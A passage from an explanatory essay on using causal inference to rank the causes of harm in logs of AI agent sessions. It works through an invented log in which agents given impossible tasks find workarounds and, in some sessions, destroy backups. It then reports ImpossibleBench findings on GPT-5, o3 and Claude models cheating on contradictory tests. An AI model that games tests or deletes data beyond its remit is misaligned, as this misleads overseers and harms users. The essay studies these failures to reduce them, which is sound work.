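Scholz and Bürkner also defend prediction as a guide to explanation, but only among causally consistent models. They simulated 28,800 datasets of 100 cases each, using a causal diagram with a treatment, an outcome and four other variables, including a confounder and a collider. They fitted 60 regressions to each dataset, varying the variables included and the mathematical form, but compared only regressions with the same variables.

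If the included variables allowed an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect, regressions that predicted better usually also estimated the effect more accurately. This held in 95% to 99% of datasets when the outcome had only a lower limit, and in 63% to 94% when it also had an upper limit. If the included variables biased the estimate, the regressions often detected an effect when the true effect was zero. In some settings they did so nearly every time, and in others more often as their predictions improved.

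Records of AI behaviour rarely meet the conditions for this result. The analyst has to know which variables are confounders and have measurements of them, but a log of tool calls doesn't normally record why a user granted a permission. The simulated outcomes were continuous, whereas harm is usually recorded as yes or no, with yes being rare. Most importantly, ranking factors means comparing regressions that contain different variables, and Scholz and Bürkner deliberately excluded such comparisons. They point out that adding a collider can improve predictions while making the estimated effect less accurate. When data are noisy, omitting a real cause sometimes improves predictions too, as with task length in the earlier example.

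Their result does support using held-out accuracy to choose the form of a regression once a researcher has decided which variables belong in it, such as whether risk rises with task length in a straight line or a curve.

### From a predictor to an effect

A researcher who has only a log can start by drawing a causal diagram with an arrow for every suspected effect. For each factor, the diagram shows which confounders to hold constant and which mediators and colliders to leave out. The regression for impossible tasks might include the team that wrote the task, since a careless team may both write impossible tasks and grant risky permissions, but it should leave out the mention of a workaround. *Reflection on modern methods* adds that a diagram implies that certain variables are statistically independent, which a researcher can check in the data. Yu and colleagues explain that adjusting for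 a confounder removes less bias when its measurement contains more random error.

Some confounders will be missing from the log. In a sensitivity analysis, the researcher calculates how strong a missing confounder would have to be to explain the whole association. Suppose that the factor has no effect and that the confounder multiplies the risk by $k$. If the confounder is present in a share $f_1$ of sessions with the factor and $f_0$ of those without it, then

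$$\text{observed risk ratio} = \frac{1 + f_1(k-1)}{1 + f_0(k-1)}$$

For a confounder that raises the risk, this ratio can't exceed $k$ or $f_1/f_0$. The broken live system could fully explain the risk ratio of 2.36 for production credentials, with $k = 5$, $f_1 = 0.66$ and $f_0 = 0.13$. To explain the risk ratio of 10 for impossible tasks, a confounder would have to multiply the risk at least tenfold and be at least ten times as common in sessions with impossible tasks as in other sessions, so an ordinary difference between teams probably wouldn't be enough. Mentioning a workaround has a risk ratio of 32, but an unwritten plan could explain all of it if the agent mentions a workaround almost only when it has such a plan. A strong association therefore helps somewhat to rule out confounding, but it does very little to rule out that the predictor is a proxy for the cause.

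A natural experiment occurs when something changes the factor for reasons unrelated to the risk of harm. Suppose an update happens to remove agents' write access to test files in one of a company's two offices. Harm falls from 2.8% of sessions to 1.6% in that office, and from 2.8% to 2.4% in the other. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, 0.8 percentage points. This assumes that harm would have followed the same trend in both offices without the update.

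Assigning the factor at random requires the fewest assumptions. If the developer repaired 1,000 randomly chosen tasks out of the 2,000 impossible ones, about 10 of the sessions with repaired tasks would be harmful, compared with about 100 of the others. Such a large effect is easy to detect, but rare harms require far more data. At a base rate of 0.01%, the developer would need about 470,000 completions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halves the risk, and more if completions from the same session resemble one another.

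### Ranking by what a change would achieve

Developers can rank causes by how much a change lowers the risk in each session it affects, or by how much of all harm it prevents. The second quantity is the attributable share. If a factor is present in a share $p$ of sessions and multiplies the risk by $R$,

$$\text{attributable share} = \frac{p(R-1)}{1 + p(R-1)}$$

For impossible tasks, $p$ is 0.2 and $R$ is 10, so the share is 1.8/2.8, or 64%. The formula is valid only if $R$ is a causal risk ratio. The observed figures for the mention give 87%, which would be wrong if suppressing the mention prevents no harm. Attributable shares can add up to more than 100%, because some harm requires two causes and removing either one prevents it.

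Suppose the agent could delete backups in 100 sessions with honest tasks, and 20 of those sessions (20%) were harmful. Of the other 7,900 sessions with honest tasks, 60 (0.8%) were harmful. The next table assumes that being able to delete backups caused the whole difference. It also assumes that the agent destroyed backups in all 20 harmful sessions, at a cost of $50,000 each, and that any other harmful session costs $500. Repairing a task costs $40, and withdrawing access to backups costs $200 a session in delays.

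| | Workaround mentioned | Impossible task | Access to backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the factor | 2,196 | 2,000 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Fall in risk per changed session | possibly none | 9 points | 19 points |
| Harmful sessions averted | possibly none | 180 | 19 |
| Attributable share | possibly zero | 64% | 7% |
| Losses averted | possibly none | $90,000 | $950,000 |
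| Cost of the change | not estimated | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| Net benefit | none, if no harm is averted | $10,000 | $930,000 |

The mention has the highest AUC, impossible tasks have the largest attributable share, and access to backups has the largest effect per session and the largest net benefit. If the loss of backups were valued at less than about $1,600, repairing the tasks would have the larger net benefit.

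A developer can also prevent harm without removing its cause. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding benchmarks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic software problems, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of tasks. The rate fell to 9% when the model could flag a faulty task for a person and stop. The same option reduced cheating by OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

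In the invented log, 200 of the harmful sessions had impossible tasks. If the option to stop reduced that number by the same proportion as it reduced GPT-5's cheating, it would prevent about 167 harmful sessions, nearly as many as fixing every impossible task would. But if no agent in the log had that option, a ranking of the log's factors would not have included it.

Other remedies in *ImpossibleBench* had different drawbacks. Hiding the tests from agents reduced cheating almost to zero, but also made the agents worse at solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance on those tasks, but the agents could still cheat in other ways. A stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on short programming problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the software problems.

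Results for later models also vary. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when a prompt told it not to. On impossible computer-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more often with such a prompt (31.6%) than with a neutral one (24.0%). Developers should therefore test a remedy on the model and kind of task it is meant for.
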